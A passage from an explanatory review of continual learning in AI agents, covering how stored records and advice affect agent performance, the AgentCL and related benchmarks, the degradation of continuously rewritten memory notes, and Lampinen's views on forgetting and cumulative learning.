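Old records led the agent to skip the cleaning step, and nearly all of the harm was in cases it couldn't solve without memory. General advice transferred better, but the agent only did as well with it as with full records after their drop in performance. The agent did best with full records of the right task alone.

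Learning the simpler task after the cleaning task lowered success on the cleaning task by 5.5 points with full records and 3.5 with advice, so an agent can forget even though its weights never change. Each test had only 100 cases, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, argue that most tests of agent memory can't show such effects clearly because their tasks have no known relationship to one another. They built controlled streams of tasks, in which parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures become useful again, and compared them with ordinary streams. The tasks cover coding, online research and language reasoning.

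AgentCL measures plasticity by whether an agent's accuracy improves on its first pass through a stream of tasks. It measures stability with a second pass through the same stream and a set of held-out tasks, which can show whether stored experience remains useful or interferes. The controlled streams separated good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than ordinary streams did. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, current designs often gained little, and memory sometimes made the agent perform worse.

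Current agents also learned unevenly from experience on other benchmarks. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in six fields, including disease forecasting and strategic games. The agents often drew conclusions that fitted only what they had just observed. In *ContinualSkillBench*, working through related tasks in order generally improved performance, but the gains differed greatly between models and fields.

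Rewriting the notes causes some of the same problems as changing shared weights. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes made from all the experience at once with notes that a model updates as tasks arrive, and reports that repeated updates can spoil useful notes. However, a developer can inspect a bad note, delete it or restore an older version, which is much harder with a change spread across millions of weights.

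### Which problems remain?

Lampinen thinks that research on continual learning spent too long on forgetting in small networks. In Lampinen's view, large models learn more than small ones largely because they have less interference, so they can keep a rare pattern until it next appears in the training data. The remaining weakness is cumulative learning. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the earlier ones better. A language model can often pick up a new task from its prompt, but there is no general method for carrying what it learned into later work.

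The results on the algorithmic tasks support this view, because the model forgot nothing but still performed worse than joint training. The results on trivia facts count against it, although Lin and colleagues' model was very small by current standards. The success of multi-stage training shows that developers can control forgetting with some effort, but not that large models hardly forget, because developers smooth the transition between stages and penalise divergence from earlier versions, as Lampinen notes.

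Lampinen suggests that notes, retrieval and self-distillation may be enough once it becomes practical for developers to combine them and update models often. If not, Lampinen says, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns from its prompt and what it stores in its weights. In animals, by contrast, memory systems overlap in time, and connections between neurons can change within milliseconds or last a lifetime.
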